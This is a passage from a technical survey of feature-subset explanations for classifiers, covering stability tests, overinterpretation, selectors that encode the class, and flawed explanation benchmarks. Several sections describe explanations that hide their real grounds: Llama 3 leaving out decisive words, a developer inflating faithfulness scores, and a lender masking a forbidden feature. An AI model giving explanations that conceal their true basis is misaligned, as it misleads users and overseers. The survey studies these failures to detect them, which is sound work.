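A test for hard stability needs fewer samples. If the true rate is below 1 − ε, the probability that all N samples keep the prediction is less than (1 − ε)^N. Requiring this to be at most δ gives

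N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε),

which is 22 samples when ε and δ are both 0.1. Features 1 and 3 of the loan model, with a rate of 0.8 at radius 1, would pass this test less than 1% of the time.

Jin and colleagues call this certifying hard stability, but passing the test shows only that probably no more than 10% of the additions change the prediction. If exactly one of an image's 147 hidden patches would change it, the subset is not hard-stable at radius 1, yet 22 samples would miss that patch 86% of the time, and 150 samples would miss it 36% of the time. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that statistical guarantees may be insufficient in some high-stakes settings, where an attacker might look for the one addition that changes the prediction.

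### Which additions the samples test

Samples at radius 10 are drawn at random from all additions of up to ten patches. Most add close to ten, because there are many more ways to add ten patches than to add one. With 147 hidden patches, 93% of the subsets at this radius add exactly ten, and fewer than one in a trillion adds exactly one. If adding any one patch changed the prediction but larger additions did not, the estimated rate of unchanged predictions at radius 10 would almost certainly be 100%.

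At very large radii, most samples instead add about half of the hidden features. A sample at radius 100 typically adds about 74 of the 147 hidden patches and almost never adds 100. The rate at radius 100 is therefore weak evidence of whether the decision holds when nearly the whole image is visible.

Jin and colleagues mention the alternative of measuring the rate separately for each exact number of added features and reporting the lowest, which avoids both problems. For features 1 and 3, the rates are 3/4 for one added feature, 2/3 for two, and 1 for three or four, so the reported value would be 2/3. This takes more samples, but it would prevent the many large additions from hiding failures among the small ones.

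### Results for images and text

Jin and colleagues tested three image classifiers (a Vision Transformer, ResNet50 and ResNet18) on 2,000 photographs, and the language model RoBERTa on 10,653 tweets. All four models are small by current standards. Each explanation consisted of the top 25% of features, ranked by LIME, SHAP, a gradient-based method (Integrated Gradients or MFABA) or at random.

On images, LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates, followed by the gradient methods, and all four did better than random subsets. On tweets, the methods were hard to tell apart. Tweets were also less suitable for testing large radii because they were short. The emotion data used for the early draft averaged only 28 tokens, so a subset of 25% left about 21 to add. When a text was too short for the larger radii, Jin and colleagues repeated the last available rate.

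Averages can hide large differences between explanations of the same image. In one example on DebugML, LIME and SHAP highlight much the same parts of a picture, but the stability rate at radius 2 is 0.37 for LIME's subset and 0.76 for SHAP's.

Xue and colleagues compared methods by how many features each needed to reach a small guaranteed radius. SHAP tended to need the fewest and simple gradients the most, but many of the results were close, and Xue and colleagues did not consider them decisive.

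The early draft reports that sampling reaches radii up to 100 times larger than smoothing does for the Vision Transformer. But the two radii mean different things, because smoothing guarantees that the prediction does not change within its radius, while sampling estimates how often it changes.

### Mild smoothing

Jin and colleagues also found that hiding fewer features, with λ at 0.5 or above, often raises the stability rate. The gain was largest for the two ResNets, and RoBERTa gained more than the Vision Transformer. These tests used random subsets, so the results reflect the classifiers more than any explanation method. According to the early draft, more smoothing did not always produce a larger gain.

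To explain the effect, Jin and colleagues write the classifier's output as a sum of contributions from single features, pairs and larger groups. A group contributes only if all its features are visible. Smoothing multiplies the contribution of a group of k features by λᵏ. At λ = 0.8, single features keep 80% of their effect and groups of three keep 51%, so smoothing reduces sudden changes caused by combinations of features. Jin and colleagues proved that if a certain bound guarantees a stability rate of at least 1 − Q, the corresponding bound for the smoothed classifier guarantees at least 1 − λQ. A guaranteed rate of 70% would rise to 76% at λ = 0.8.

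This result improves a lower bound on the stability rate, not necessarily the rate itself, and it assumes the margin stays the same. Smoothing can shrink the margin because it also weakens the features in S. Suppose the lender averages its scores over masked copies with λ = 0.9. The score for features 1 and 3 becomes 0.9 × 6 − 5.5 = −0.1, which is a refusal. Adding feature 2, 4 or 5 changes the decision back to an approval, so the stability rate at radius 1 falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Mild smoothing with λ = 0.5 also lowered accuracy by about 8 percentage points for the Vision Transformer and about 11 for RoBERTa.

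### A stable subset can give the wrong decision

The stability rate compares each larger subset with S, not with the full input. The missed payment (feature 6) alone scores −7.5, so the lender refuses. Adding any two other features raises the score to −0.5 at most, still a refusal. Feature 6 is therefore hard-stable at radius 2, with a perfect stability rate, even though the lender approved the applicant on the full input.

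Xue and colleagues call an explanation consistent if the subset alone gives the same decision as the full input. Checking this takes only one more run of the classifier. Without this check, a low stability rate is also hard to interpret. For example, feature 1 alone leads to a refusal, and its stability rate at radius 1 is 4/6, but the two additions that change the decision, features 2 and 3, both restore the applicant's actual approval.

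Xue and colleagues also define a test called decremental stability, which includes this check. It starts from the full input, hides up to r features outside S, and requires the decision to match the one for S every time, including when nothing is hidden. Features 1 and 3 pass at radius 1, because hiding any one of the other four features leaves a score of at least 0.5. They fail at radius 2, because hiding features 2 and 4 lowers the score to −0.5. In the experiments with smoothed classifiers, the guaranteed radii were larger for this test than for the one that adds features to S, probably because the classifier saw more of the input and was more confident.

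## Subsets that keep the decision but misreport its grounds

Suppose every photograph in a collection of cats and dogs has a black pixel in its top left corner and another in its top right. An explanation program processes the whole photograph, then outputs only the left pixel if the animal is a cat and only the right pixel if it is a dog. A second program that receives this single pixel can identify the animal every time from the pixel's position. The subset preserves the decision but leaves out the part of the photograph that contained the evidence, since both corners are black whichever animal is shown.

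An explanation encodes the class when its choice of features, rather than their values, indicates the class. A subset can also mislead without encoding if a search finds pixels that happen to trigger a class but that the network did not rely on for its original decision.

### How backward selection works

Carter and colleagues find sufficient input subsets with a search called backward selection. Starting with the full input, the search tries masking each remaining feature and masks the one whose loss lowers the model's confidence least, repeating this until every feature is masked. It then restores features in reverse order until the confidence reaches the required threshold. The restored features are the subset. The search does not stop masking when the confidence first falls below the threshold, because the confidence can recover as more features are masked.

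Next, the search masks this whole subset and repeats on the remaining features until they no longer reach the threshold. The user gets several subsets that share no features, each of which produces the decision by itself.

In the loan model, masking replaces a feature with its average value, 0.5. An applicant with every feature masked scores exactly 0, just short of approval, so restoring any one feature she has gets her approved. For the applicant with all five features, the search therefore returns five subsets of one feature each. Feature 5 alone counts as sufficient because it raises the score to 0.5. But if coin flips set the other four features, the lender approves only 9 of 16 applicants who have feature 5, compared with half of all applicants. A higher confidence threshold for the masked input makes the result more meaningful. At 99%, the first subset contains four of the five features.

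### Confident decisions on meaningless pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, applied backward selection to image classifiers, including some for CIFAR-10, a dataset of 1,024-pixel photographs in ten classes. They kept the 5% of pixels that the search masked last, about 51 per image, and set the rest to the average value. They tested the original networks on these pixels and also trained new networks on them. The table gives both accuracies.

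| Network | Original, full image | Original, chosen 5% | Original, random 5% | New, chosen 5% | New, random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

The original networks were almost as accurate on the chosen pixels alone as on the full images, and their confidence was slightly higher. Four participants classified 100 of these sparse images and got 19% right on average, while people get about 94% of the full images right.

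The results were similar on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Inception v3 needed only 9% of the pixels on average to reach 90% confidence, and many of those pixels lay near the image borders. They showed mainly the plate and table for a pizza, and sky for a traffic light. A new Inception v3 trained on 10% of the pixels reached 71% accuracy, compared with 77% for the original on full images.

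Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, which occurs when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to people. They argue that the networks learned real statistical patterns in these pixels because the patterns predict the labels in these datasets. If so, a faithful explanation should show the sky, and one that highlighted the traffic light would mislead the user.

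Alternatively, the search might find a subset that makes the network confident even if the network based its decision on something else. The search looks for such a subset, and there are more than 10⁸⁶ ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024.

In *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022) ran a gradient-based version of the search on a Vision Transformer, using four random ImageNet photographs and five random classes, including gibbon, iguana and shovel. For all 20 combinations, they found a subset of the photograph's pixels that the network assigned to the random class with more than 90% confidence. A subset that the network classifies as a shovel cannot explain its decision about a photograph of something else. Chefer and colleagues therefore compare the search to an adversarial attack that hides pixels instead of altering them.

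Twenty cases are enough to show that an input subset can be sufficient for a decision without being its basis, but they don't show that the networks did not use the pixels found for their actual decisions. One way to test whether they did would be to compare how many pixels the search needs for the predicted class and for random classes.

Other results from 2020 also fit both readings. Subsets found with one ResNet18 kept 95% accuracy on that network but only 26% on a second ResNet18, trained on the same images from a different random start. Carter and colleagues take this as a sign that many different patterns can predict the labels. But we would also expect poor transfer if the search exploited the quirks of a single network. The search method did affect the subsets. Those for ResNet20 clustered along the bottom border because of how the program broke ties, and a faster version of the search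 produced a different pattern.

The retraining results cannot show whether the selected pixels contain better evidence of the class than random ones, although a new network shares none of the old one's quirks. Random pixels do carry some information, because networks trained on them reached about 50% accuracy, five times the rate of guessing. Networks trained on the selected pixels reached more than 92%, but the search chose those pixels to support the class that the original network had predicted, so their positions may reveal that prediction. A new network could learn to read the positions, as in the example of the black corners, and so do better than one trained on random pixels, which offer no such clue.

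A small subset may still be a warning sign, because subsets were consistently smaller for images that the networks misclassified. Hiding a random fifth of the pixels during training and testing made the subsets larger and raised ResNet20's accuracy on distorted images from 69% to 75%. All these networks date from 2021 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current image models.

### Selectors trained to explain

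Backward selection needs many model runs for each input. A faster approach is to train a network, the selector, to choose the subset in one step. A second network, the predictor, uses the chosen features to predict the class. Both train together, so the selector learns to choose features that help the predictor.

In L2X, from *Learning to Explain* (2018), the user sets the number of features, k, and a selector searches for the k features that share the most information with the model's output. INVASE (2019) lets the number of features vary from one input to the next and penalizes each selected feature.

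Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) that this kind of training can reward encoding. Suppose the input determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes. The selector receives the whole input, so it can work out the class by itself. It can then select feature 1 to signal the first class, feature 2 to signal the second, and so on, regardless of those features' values. The predictor learns this code and makes no errors. Selecting more features increases the penalty and cannot improve the predictions, so the best solution under the training objective selects at most one feature per input.

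The capacity of such a code grows quickly with the number of pixels shown. On MNIST, a selector that shows at most one of the 784 pixels can send 785 different messages, more than enough to identify one of ten digits. With up to two pixels, it can send about 308,000, enough to convey the selector's confidence as well.

Jethani and colleagues built an evaluator called EVAL-X to detect encoding. It learns to predict the class from random subsets of features, each included or hidden by a coin flip. Because the flips are independent of the class, EVAL-X can learn only from the values of the visible features. Their own explanation method, REAL-X, trains its predictor in the same way and then trains a selector to choose features for it. The table shows how accurately the method's own predictor and EVAL-X classify MNIST digits from the same selected pixels.

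| Method | Own predictor | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X appeared to recognize digits from a single pixel 96% of the time, but EVAL-X was right only 11.4% of the time on the same pixels, little better than guessing. EVAL-X's figure may be somewhat too low, because the coin flips used in its training leave about 392 pixels visible on average, so it almost never saw a single pixel alone. But no pixel's brightness alone could identify a digit 96% of the time.

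On chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart, L2X's own predictor was right 75% of the time and EVAL-X only 54%. Two radiologists also ranked four methods' selections on 50 X-rays and nearly always put REAL-X first. Their ranking is evidence that the selections were plausible, while the EVAL-X results bear more directly on whether they were faithful.

### Leaving out the feature that decides which others matter

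A selector can also show relevant features while hiding part of the evidence. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether patients with chest pain will die. If troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, is high, a heart scan is the most useful test, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can use troponin to choose which image to show, but never show troponin itself. The predictor can then infer the troponin result from which image it receives.

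One test used artificial data in which the sign of feature 11 decides which other features determine the outcome, so feature 11 matters in every case. REAL-X always selected it, while L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases, depending on the dataset, and INVASE in 38% to 47%.

*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) extends the earlier proof about hidden switches without requiring each branch to use a different set of features. A switch is a feature for which only the range matters, not the exact value. For example, temperature is a switch if a café's profit depends on hot drinks below 20°C and on cold drinks above it. If the program replaces hidden features with 0, the selector can hide the temperature on every warm day. The predictor then learns that a temperature of 0 means "warm" and loses no accuracy.

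The selector can leave out the temperature for whichever range is most common. If 70% of days are warm, a selector that leaves it out on those days scores better in training than the correct one. On artificial data with two equally common ranges, INVASE identified the switch in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%, close to the 50% that such a selector would give.

*Hide&Seek*, the paper's own method, replaces hidden features with random values from the data, so the predictor cannot easily detect which features are hidden. In its typical run, it identified the switch in every case, as did REAL-X. It took 5 seconds, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and more than an hour for INVASE.

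Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage would be impossible if the replacement values came from the correct conditional distribution. Their argument treats the set of hidden features as fixed, but the selector chooses it based on the input. Suppose half of all days are warm, the selector hides the temperature only on those days, and half of the random replacements are warm. A warm reading then always means a warm day, while a third of the cold readings also come from warm days. The readings still leak information about the day, but they no longer always identify it. Hiding the switch now reduces accuracy, which removes most of the incentive to hide it.

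*Hide&Seek* also blends each feature with its replacement instead of hiding it completely, and it counts a feature as important if more than half of the original value remains. A feature with 40% of its value left would count as unimportant, even though the predictor could still use it. The method was less precise on real credit records, whose features are strongly correlated. In the three tasks with a switch, 28% to 39% of the features it selected were irrelevant.

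### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define encoding by comparing two probabilities. Let y be the class. An explanation method encodes if, for some subset S and values a that it actually shows,

Pr[ y | x_S = a, and the method chose S ] ≠ Pr[ y | x_S = a ].

The right side uses only the values of the selected features, while the left side also uses the fact that the method selected them. In the opening example, a black left corner alone gives a 50% probability of a cat, but knowing that the program chose the left corner raises it to 100%. A method that always selects the same features cannot encode, because its choice carries no information.

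One of their examples has three yes/no features, A, B and C, each set by a coin flip. If C is present, the class equals A with 90% probability. Otherwise it equals B with 90% probability. An explanation method that shows only A when C is present and only B when C is absent never shows C itself. Someone who knows only the value of A can predict the class with 70% accuracy, because A is irrelevant half the time. Knowing that the method chose A raises this to 90%, because the choice reveals that C is present.

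The EVAL-X score is the average logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gives to the correct class. Scores closer to 0 are better, and guessing between two equally likely classes scores −0.69. Puli and colleagues proved that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. But the best score may require more features than the user wants, and among explanations with lower scores, one that encodes can beat one that doesn't. So they proposed STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score. The penalty is a weight, α, times the information that the choice of features adds to their values. The scores for the three-feature example at α = 20 are as follows.

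| Features shown | EVAL-X | Information added by the choice | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, with A or B | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Always A | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| A or B, without C | −0.44 | 0.10 | −2.48 |

EVAL-X ranks the explanation that hides C above the one that always shows A. STRIPE-X reverses the order here for any α above about 1.7. The theorem behind it guarantees that some α works for each pair of explanations, but it doesn't guarantee that one value works for all of them. A method that encodes only slightly could still score well at α = 20. Trained models also have to estimate both parts of the score, and their errors could penalize an explanation that doesn't encode.

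Puli and colleagues found that even REAL-X encodes when it can select only one feature. In their four-patch images, the colour of one patch decided which of two animal pictures determined the label. REAL-X always selected the relevant animal and never the colour. Its perfect record with switch features came from tests in which it could select as many features as it needed. A strict limit on the number of features can therefore cause encoding even if the predictor never learns a code.

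Language models can do the same in their own explanations. The researchers gave Llama 3, a 2024 model, short reviews such as one that called the day "resplendent" and the movie "hollow". Each review ended with either "that is it" or an instruction to swap the adjectives. The prompt asked for the sentiment about the movie and all the words the answer was based on. In more than 70% of cases, the model named the correct adjective but not the closing words that determined which adjective applied. Its STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below the −0.69 for guessing. A user who saw only "hollow" would not know that a different ending would have reversed the sentiment.

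### Explaining an answer that is already known

A method can also leak the decision by selecting evidence for a particular answer. In the loan model, feature 1 alone leads to approval 81% of the time. A method that selects subsets with a high same-decision probability (SDP) may select feature 1 to explain an approval but would not select it to explain a refusal. Someone who knows that the method selected feature 1 can therefore infer approval with certainty, although the feature's value alone makes approval only 81% likely.

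This invalidates any score based on how well the explanation predicts the decision, unless the score uses only the feature values. It does not mislead the applicant, who already knows the decision.

The problem is worse if the method receives the true outcome. Suppose two borrowers have identical records, with a steady job and a large debt, but one repays and the other defaults. A method that explains outcomes might name the job for the first borrower and the debt for the second. No model could tell the two apart from their records, yet the explanations predict both outcomes correctly. Jethani and others called this label leakage in 2023. Puli and colleagues treat it as separate from encoding, which they define for methods that see only the input.

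### Benchmarks that reward encoding

A common test of explanations is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It removes the selected features from every input, trains a new model on what remains, and measures how far accuracy falls. A large fall is supposed to mean the features were important. Retraining avoids testing a model on inputs unlike its training data, but the new model can also learn from the pattern of removed features.

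If an explanation correctly highlights the animal in every photograph, removing the highlighted pixels leaves a hole in the shape of a cat or a dog. A retrained network can classify the images by the shape of the hole, so its accuracy stays high and a good explanation looks bad. If the test instead keeps the highlighted region and removes the rest, the same outline makes the explanation look better than it is. Rong and others identified this leak in 2022 and proposed filling in removed pixels with a noisy average of their neighbours, which makes the outline harder to see.

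ROAR can also miss encoding when the shape reveals nothing. In the three-feature example, removing A when C is present, or B when C is absent, leaves nothing that predicts the class, so the explanation gets the best possible score even though it never shows C. The same happened with the images made from four patches, where higher scores are better on all three tests.

| What the explanation shows | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
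|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and the relevant animal | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the same patch | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| The relevant animal, without the colour | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| A patch chosen to suit the prediction | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| A patch whose position signals the class | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |

EVAL-X flags the last explanation because the values in the patch are uninformative. It has more difficulty flagging the one above it, which is made by predicting the class from the whole image and then finding the patch that best supports this prediction. The patch may look like a dog even if it had no influence on the label. EVAL-X has the same weakness with the search for shovel-like pixels.

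Hsia and others warned in 2023 that a method could raise its EVAL-X score in this way. They also showed that a developer can raise the sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores used for text without changing a model's predictions or explanations on ordinary inputs, because both scores depend on how the model handles fragments of text.

The film review in the earlier example had a probability of 0.95, a sufficiency score of 0.05 and a comprehensiveness score of 0.40. Suppose the developer adds a component that recognizes such fragments and sets the probability to 1 when the input contains only the named words and to 0 when it contains only the rest. The sufficiency score improves to −0.05 and the comprehensiveness score to 0.95. The probabilities for complete reviews and the words named in the explanations stay the same, so users learn nothing more about the model's decisions.

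### What a further test must show

A test for encoding must first show that the selected values contain the evidence. The model used to evaluate them should not be trained on the selector's choices, and it should predict clearly better from the selected values than from no features. When the aim is to explain a classifier, this model should predict the classifier's decisions, not the true labels.

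The test must also show that the selection adds no information about the class beyond those values. This requires comparing inputs that have the same values but different selections. In the three-feature example, among inputs where A is present, the class equals A 90% of the time when the method chose A, but only 50% when it chose B. Without encoding, the two rates would be equal. For the photographs with black corners, it is enough to give the second program the left corner of a dog photograph. If it outputs "cat", it is using the pixel's position.

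The choice of features in a sufficient reason cannot encode the classifier's decision, because every input with the selected values gets the same decision. The choice can add a little information about the decision when a subset's SDP is 95%, and can provide almost all of it when the SDP is close to the baseline.

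## What a user may infer from a feature subset

If a lender tells an applicant that certain features explain her approval, what she may conclude depends on how the lender tested those features.

| Guarantee | What the user may conclude | What the user must know |
|---|---|---|
| Certain: features 1 and 3 | The model approves everyone who has both | The domain: which combinations of the other features count as possible |
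| Probabilistic: feature 1 | The model approves about 81% of applicants who have it | The distribution of the other features, and how common approval is |
| Margin: features 1 and 2 | Nobody who has both scores below 1.5 | The domain, and the applicant's own score of 5.5 |
| Small changes: feature 1 | The model still approves this applicant if she keeps feature 1 and loses up to two others | The distance allowed, and how it is measured |

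The conditions in the last column can change the conclusion. The 81% figure applies when half of all applicants have each of the other features. If only a quarter had each one, the lender would approve 47% of applicants with feature 1. Similarly, feature 1 is no longer enough if three other features may change instead of two.

All four conclusions apply to one version of the model. If the lender retrains it or moves the threshold, someone has to repeat the test.

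### Conclusions that do not follow

Features outside the subset can still matter. For the applicant with all five features, the sufficient reason {2, 3, 5} makes feature 1 irrelevant only while she keeps features 2, 3 and 5. If she loses feature 2, her score is 2.5 with feature 1 and −1.5 without it.

The lender could easily exploit this gap. If feature 1 were forbidden, the lender could hide its use by giving every applicant with all five features the explanation {2, 3, 4}, which is true but omits feature 1. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* offers a better check by combining all the sufficient reasons for a decision into a "complete reason", which can reveal whether the decision depends on a protected feature.

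A user also can't infer that changing a listed feature would change the decision. Features 1 and 2 guarantee the applicant's approval, but she would still be approved without feature 1, with a score of 1.5, or without feature 2, with a score of 2.5. The lender refuses her only if she loses both.

The same mistake can lead to bad advice after a refusal. Suppose an applicant has only features 4 and 5. The absence of features 1 and 2 guarantees her refusal, because the other three weights add up to only 4. If she acquires feature 2, her score rises to −0.5 and the lender still refuses her. If she acquires feature 1 instead, her score rises to 0.5, which is enough for approval. A contrastive set would have directly identified feature 1 as the one to acquire.

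Even that advice depends on her other features staying the same. If feature 1 were a better-paid job and feature 5 were a long time with one employer, she would gain the first and lose the second by changing jobs, and her score would be −0.5. Beckers (2022) argues in *Causal Explanations and XAI* that a sufficient explanation can guide action only if it specifies which other variables are assumed to be safe from intervention.

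Users may also mistake one subset for the whole explanation, although the first applicant's approval has five minimal sufficient reasons. In the loan model, the lender approves 16 of the 32 possible applicants, and only eight of those 16 have both features 1 and 2. Someone who read {1, 2} as a requirement would wrongly expect the lender to refuse the other eight. Together, the five reasons cover all 16 approvals. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) argues more generally that a factor is necessary to the extent that it covers all the pathways to an outcome, so measuring necessity requires the full set of minimal sufficient factors. *Let Me Explain, Again* (Pilgrim, Bharti and colleagues, 2026) is about this multiplicity of reasons.

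The approval rate for a group may be a wrong estimate for a member about whom more is known. The lender approves 81% of applicants who have feature 1. Among these applicants, it approves only 62.5% of those who lack feature 2 and 25% of those who lack both features 2 and 3. An applicant usually knows all her features, so 81% is rarely the best estimate of her chances.

Probabilistic explanations can contradict each other. The lender refuses 7 in 8 applicants who lack features 2 and 3, so an applicant who has feature 1 but lacks those two matches both a rule that predicts approval with 81% precision and a rule that predicts refusal with 88% precision. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that anchors with opposite predictions can apply to the same case, though they expect this to be rare. They suggest warning the user and perhaps raising the required precision. Sufficient reasons avoid this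 conflict because no input can match sufficient reasons for opposite decisions.

### Sufficient and necessary features

A sufficient subset contains enough evidence for the decision, but other features may contain enough evidence too. A feature is necessary if losing it alone would reverse the decision. The applicant with all five features has no necessary feature, since she would still be approved after losing any one of them. For an applicant who lacks only feature 3, the minimal sufficient reasons are {1, 2} and {1, 4, 5}. Feature 1 is necessary for her approval because it is in both.

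Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2025), in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, define both properties for sets of features and propose a measure that combines them. Let f_S be the model's average output when the features in S are fixed, f_F its average output when only the free features keep their original values, and f_∅ its average output when nothing is fixed. Then

sufficiency gap = |f(x) − f_S|,

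necessity gap = |f_F − f_∅|.

A set of features is sufficient if fixing it almost restores the original output. It is necessary if fixing only the other features barely moves the output from its starting point. Necessity is stricter than being contrastive, which only requires that changing the set's features can reverse the decision. The table applies both measures to the applicant with all five features, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0 and setting each unfixed feature by a coin flip.

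| Subset | Approval rate with the subset fixed | Sufficiency gap | Approval rate with only the others fixed | Necessity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 81% | 0.19 | 100% | 0.50 |
| {2, 3, 5} | 100% | 0 | 88% | 0.38 |
| {1, 2} | 100% | 0 | 75% | 0.25 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 100% | 0 | 63% | 0.13 |

The last three subsets are equally sufficient, but {1, 2, 3} leaves much less evidence outside. The difference comes from the threshold. Approval requires only a little more than half of the total weight, so the applicant has more evidence than necessary, and a small subset can leave a lot of it out. If the output is the score instead of the decision, the two gaps are always equal in this model, because each is half the weight of the free features.

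Among subsets up to a chosen size, Bharti and colleagues minimize a weighted average of the sufficiency gap (weight α) and the necessity gap (weight 1 − α). If the average is ε, the sufficiency gap is at most ε/α and the necessity gap is at most ε/(1 − α). With α = ½ and at most three features, the best subset for the loan applicant is {1, 2, 3}, whose average gap is 1/16. A search for sufficiency alone would not favor this subset over {1, 2}.

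A 2024 version of the paper reports experiments on a network that detects bleeding in brain scans. In the example scans, the sufficient sets marked one or two of the bleeds but never all. One sufficient set contained only the bleeding in the left frontal lobe, although the right frontal lobe was affected too. The necessary sets contained at least part of every bleed. A doctor who mistook a sufficient set for a full list of the findings could miss a bleed.

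The same version tested a network that recognizes smiles. The sufficient set was the smile itself. The mouth was not necessary, because a generative model that kept the rest of the face and redrew the mouth always drew another smile. The necessary set also included the dimples and eyes, and when the model redrew all of these areas, half of the faces no longer smiled. As with other conditional draws, the test can include areas the classifier never uses. A classifier that used only the mouth would produce the same pattern if the generative model could predict a smile from the eyes.

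The paper also tested four popular attribution methods on both kinds of image. Many of the methods' explanations were sufficient, but none of the methods reliably found small necessary sets. A standard method may therefore not show a user what the decision depended on.

### When Shapley values and subsets disagree

A feature subset can mislead even for a very simple model, and so can importance weights shown beside it. Camburu and colleagues wrote three toy models that rate beer reviews. Each opinion word has a fixed value, such as 1 for "amazing", 0.6 for "good" or −0.6 for "bad", and applies to the closest mention of taste, smell or appearance. One model adds the scores for all three aspects and limits the total to between −1 and 1. Another uses only the smell score, and the third uses only the taste score.

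| Model and review | Minimal sufficient subset | Largest Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Overall: amazing appearance, good smell, bad taste | "amazing", "appearance" | "amazing" 0.52, "good" 0.40, "bad" −0.23 |
| Smell only: tastes horrible, peculiar smell | "peculiar", "smell" | "smell" −0.29, "Tastes" 0.26, "horrible" −0.14 |
| Taste only: tastes amazing, smell also amazing | "Tastes" with either "amazing" | "Tastes" 0.58, first "amazing" 0.42 |

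In the overall review, the good smell and the bad taste cancel exactly. The subset omits both, so a user would not learn that the model uses them. The Shapley values include them but do not show that they cancel. They also give the word "smell" five times the weight of "taste" (0.15 against 0.03), although the model treats the two aspects equally.

The subset is the better explanation for the smell model. "Horrible" describes the taste, which this model ignores, yet it gets a slightly larger Shapley value than "peculiar", the word that determined the score. This happens because Shapley values also depend on the model's output for reviews with words removed. When "Tastes" is removed, the smell is the closest aspect to "horrible", so the model treats "horrible" as describing the smell. When Camburu and colleagues changed "horrible" to "amazing", the output stayed at −0.3, but the Shapley value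 for "Tastes" fell from 0.26 to 0.02.

In the taste model's review, the second "amazing" describes the smell, but it forms a minimal sufficient subset with "Tastes" because it applies to the taste once the first "amazing" is removed. The subset is valid but does not reflect how the model rated the full review. The Shapley values reflect that rating better, with only 0.08 for the second "amazing".

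Camburu and colleagues suggest that showing both the feature subset and the Shapley values could help. For a review that calls a film "good" and then "nice", their film model returns 0.7 because of "nice". The subset contains only "nice", while the Shapley values are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good". From both, the user can infer that "nice" was enough and that "good" would have mattered if "nice" had been absent. Camburu and colleagues did not test this on users.

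They also point out that many programs return only one minimal subset, and that Carter and colleagues' method returns only subsets with no features in common. Any two of the loan applicant's five sufficient reasons share a feature, because each has a weight of at least 6 and her total is 11. A program with Carter and colleagues' restriction would therefore give her one explanation and omit the other four.

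### Studies with anchors

The best-known evidence that feature subsets help people is the user study by Ribeiro and colleagues, which compared anchors with LIME's importance weights. The 26 participants were students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. They saw ten of a model's predictions, then one explanation, then a second. Before the first explanation and after each one, they predicted what the model would do in ten new cases, and they could answer "I don't know". The models' tasks included predicting people's income and whether released prisoners would be rearrested.

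| Task and explanations | Cases answered | Correct when answered | Seconds per case | Correct out of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, none | 79.6% | 54.8% | 29.8 | 44% |
| Income, one from LIME | 89.2% | 68.3% | 28.5 | 61% |
| Income, one anchor | 43.1% | 100% | 13.0 | 43% |
| Income, two from LIME | 78.5% | 89.9% | 37.8 | 71% |
| Income, two anchors | 62.3% | 87.4% | 10.5 | 54% |
| Rearrest, none | 63.5% | 83.1% | 35.7 | 53% |
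| Rearrest, one from LIME | 55.4% | 98.1% | 24.6 | 54% |
| Rearrest, one anchor | 24.6% | 97.8% | 14.4 | 24% |
| Rearrest, two from LIME | 63.1% | 72.9% | 24.4 | 46% |
| Rearrest, two anchors | 45.4% | 95.8% | 19.2 | 43% |

With anchors, students answered faster and were usually right when they answered, but they answered fewer cases, so LIME led to more correct predictions overall. The pattern was similar when a model answered questions about two pictures. With one anchor, 93% of students' answers were right for one picture and 99% for the other, but they answered only about 30% of the questions. Whether this is an advantage depends on how serious a mistake would be. Anchors may suit a user who can ask someone else in doubtful cases better than one who has to decide every case.

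Later researchers cite this study as evidence for sufficient subsets. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, for example, cites it for the claim that users predict a model's decisions more accurately after seeing several such explanations than after seeing importance weights. With two explanations, this was true for the rearrest data but not for the income data, where users were slightly more accurate with LIME on the cases they answered.

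Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed a stricter test. Participants had to predict the model's output for every case, and the model was right in half of the cases, so guessing the true answer did not help. They predicted before and after seeing explanations, which isolated the effect of the explanations. In forward tests, they predicted the model's output for new cases. In counterfactual tests, they saw a case and the model's output, then predicted the output for an edited version of the case. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) still distinguishes forward from counterfactual tests, and warns that language models standing in for human participants can bypass the explanations.

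Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 responses in 39 tests with undergraduates who had taken a computer science or statistics course. The data were film reviews and the Adult income records. Of the methods they tested, only anchors are feature subsets. The prototype method compares a case with a similar known one, and the decision boundary method shows edits that reverse the prediction. The combined explanation includes the other four methods. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, and an asterisk marks results that were statistically significant at the 5% level.

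| Explanation | Film reviews | Income | Forward tests | Counterfactual tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3* | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5* |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
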